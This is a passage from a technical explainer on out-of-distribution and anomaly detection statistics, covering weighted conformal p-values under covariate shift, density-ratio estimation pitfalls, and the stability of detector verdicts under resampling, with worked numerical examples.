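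p = [w(new) + sum of w over held-out inputs that score at least as high] / [w(new) + sum of w over all held-out inputs]

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out ID images show daytime scenes and 100 show night scenes, but after deployment half of the ID images are night scenes. Each daytime image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night image gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If nine daytime and nine night images score at least as high as a new night image, its ordinary p-value is 19/1001, or 0.019, and its weighted p-value is 55/1005, or 0.055. The weighted p-value is right for the new mix, because 1% of daytime images and 9% of night images score that high, which is 5% overall.

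Weighting works only if the calibration data include the new conditions. Hennhöfer and colleagues state this as a support condition, which requires every region where new ID inputs occur to have positive probability in the calibration distribution. If the calibration set contains no night images, reweighting it cannot reveal how ordinary night images score.

A few night images aren't enough either. If the calibration set had only two, each would need a weight of 250, and so would a new night image. The new image's p-value could then never fall below 250/1,250, or 0.2, so a detector that flags p-values of at most 0.05 would accept every night image, however strange.

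The ratio is known in this example, but engineers usually have to estimate it. They learn it from samples of both distributions, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes. One way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The estimate is least reliable where old inputs are rare, which is where unfamiliar inputs tend to lie and where the weights are largest.

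If the new samples include OOD inputs, the classifier can easily separate them from the old data, so it gives them large weights. This raises their p-values and can cause the detector to miss them. A cluster of unusual new inputs could be drifted ID inputs or a new class, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between the two. The engineer therefore needs new samples that are known to be ID.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that estimated weights can make the threshold less variable in large samples than the true weights would. The proof applies to some models of the ratio that are fitted partly on the calibration inputs. But this result concerns random error. If the model of the ratio has the wrong form, more data won't correct the weights.

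Weighting also complicates control of the false discovery rate. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) explain that weighted p-values may lack the kind of dependence that lets the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure control this rate for ordinary conformal p-values. A different selection procedure controls the rate when the weights are known. If the weights are estimated from separate data, the guarantee depends on the size of the estimation error. In one test by Hennhöfer and colleagues, weighting brought the false discovery rate back under control at a nominal level of 10%.

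Even valid weights can make outliers harder to find. Hennhöfer and Preisach show that the share of outliers found can differ between two cases even when the old and new data overlap equally overall. The share depends on how much weight falls on the highest-scoring calibration inputs. In the example above, nine night images contribute 45 of the 50 units of weight at or above the new score, so a few images largely determine the p-value.

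### A different sample of the same data

A detector's output depends on the sample used to train it, so the output can change even if the distribution of inputs does not. In *A Ranking Stability Measure for Quantifying the Robustness of Anomaly Detection Methods*, Perini, Galvin and Vercruyssen measure how consistently a detector ranks inputs when its training data vary. An operator may also want to know whether the verdict on a single input would change.

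Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis (2020), in *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions*, call the probability that it would stay the same the detector's confidence. Their method needs no labels. If t of the n training scores are at or below the input's score, they estimate the chance that a random training input scores no higher as

p̂ = (1 + t) / (2 + n)

The detector labels an input as an outlier if it ranks in the top share γ of the training data, where γ is the expected share of outliers. The input would get this label again if enough scores in a new sample were lower than its own. The confidence in an outlier label is therefore

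P(B ≥ n(1 − γ) + 1), where B follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p̂

With 1,000 training inputs and γ = 10%, an input that scores above 905 of them is labelled an outlier with about 66% confidence, and one that scores above 950 of them is labelled an outlier with more than 99.9% confidence.

p̂ is only a rank, although Perini and colleagues call it an outlier probability. An input ranked in the middle of the training data gets 0.5, and the average over that data is about 0.5 whether 1% or 20% of the inputs are outliers. The confidence measures only how likely an input is to rank in the top 10% again, not how many of the flagged inputs are truly outliers.

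Using ranks also causes trouble when the training data contain no outliers. The threshold is then the highest training score, and the confidence formula becomes p̂ⁿ. For an input that scores above all 1,000 training inputs, the confidence is (1001/1002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, however far the input scores above the highest training score. An operator who follows *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) and withholds verdicts with low stability should therefore check how the method treats extreme scores.

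Perini and colleagues keep the input's score fixed and let the threshold vary. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, keep the threshold fixed and let the score vary. They redraw the detector's reference set 200 times by sampling from it with replacement, a method known as the bootstrap, and compute the input's score each time. The standard deviation of these scores is the verdict instability, T. If the scores are roughly normal, then

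chance that the verdict flips ≈ Φ(−|s − τ| / T)

where s is the score, τ the threshold and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

Their detector measures the distance from an input to the nearest class average and adds a penalty if the input lies unusually close to the average of all the data. They derive a formula that predicts T without resampling:

T ≈ √(σ² / n_c + λ² × variance of the penalty)

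Here σ is the spread of the nearest class along the line from the class average to the input, n_c is the number of reference examples in that class, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The formula works because a new sample moves the class average slightly, and only movement along that line changes the distance much. If σ is 2 and the penalty is inactive, 400 examples give T = 0.1 and 100 examples give T = 0.2. A score 0.1 above the threshold would then have a 16% chance of falling below it with 400 examples and a 31% chance with 100.

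The formula has no fitted parameters, and it explained between 82% and 97% of the variation in the bootstrap values on four image datasets. On skin-lesion images with between 80 and 4,693 examples per class, replacing each class size in the formula with the average reduced the explained variation from 92% to 28%.

Lee and Kang then compared 11 common OOD scores with the instability of this detector's verdicts. On both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine of the 11 correlated negatively with instability, including energy, the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance. Inputs that looked stranger tended to get more stable scores from the detector, because they usually lay in directions along which the known classes vary little. Some of these correlations were weak, such as −0.07 for the softmax score on ImageNet. The other two scores, which estimate how spread out the data are near the input, rose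 with instability.

This matters if an operator withholds high-scoring inputs in the belief that their verdicts are the least reliable. Lee and Kang removed up to half of the inputs in this way and compared the average instability of those that remained with the result of removing inputs at random:

| Score used to remove inputs | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of distances to neighbours | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
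| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Softmax | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

A positive number means the remaining inputs were less stable than after random removal. Energy and softmax did better on the skin lesions because they also reflect how common each class is, and large classes have more stable averages.

The nine scores can still be good detectors despite this finding. A very strange input should be classified the same way with almost any reference set, and T doesn't account for how far the input's score is from the threshold. Lee and Kang also measured the instability of their own detector, but didn't resample the other scores. When they instead tested how well the scores predict classification errors, their ranking almost reversed.

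A stable verdict can still be wrong. If the network represents images of a new class much like those of a known class, the detector will wrongly accept them with every reference set. A 1% chance of a flip also doesn't mean that a flagged input has a 99% chance of being OOD, because T includes neither the base rate nor how OOD inputs score. Resampling reuses the old data, so it can't reveal drift. For example, a detector with 10,000 daytime reference images may give very stable verdicts on night scenes and still flag nearly all of them.
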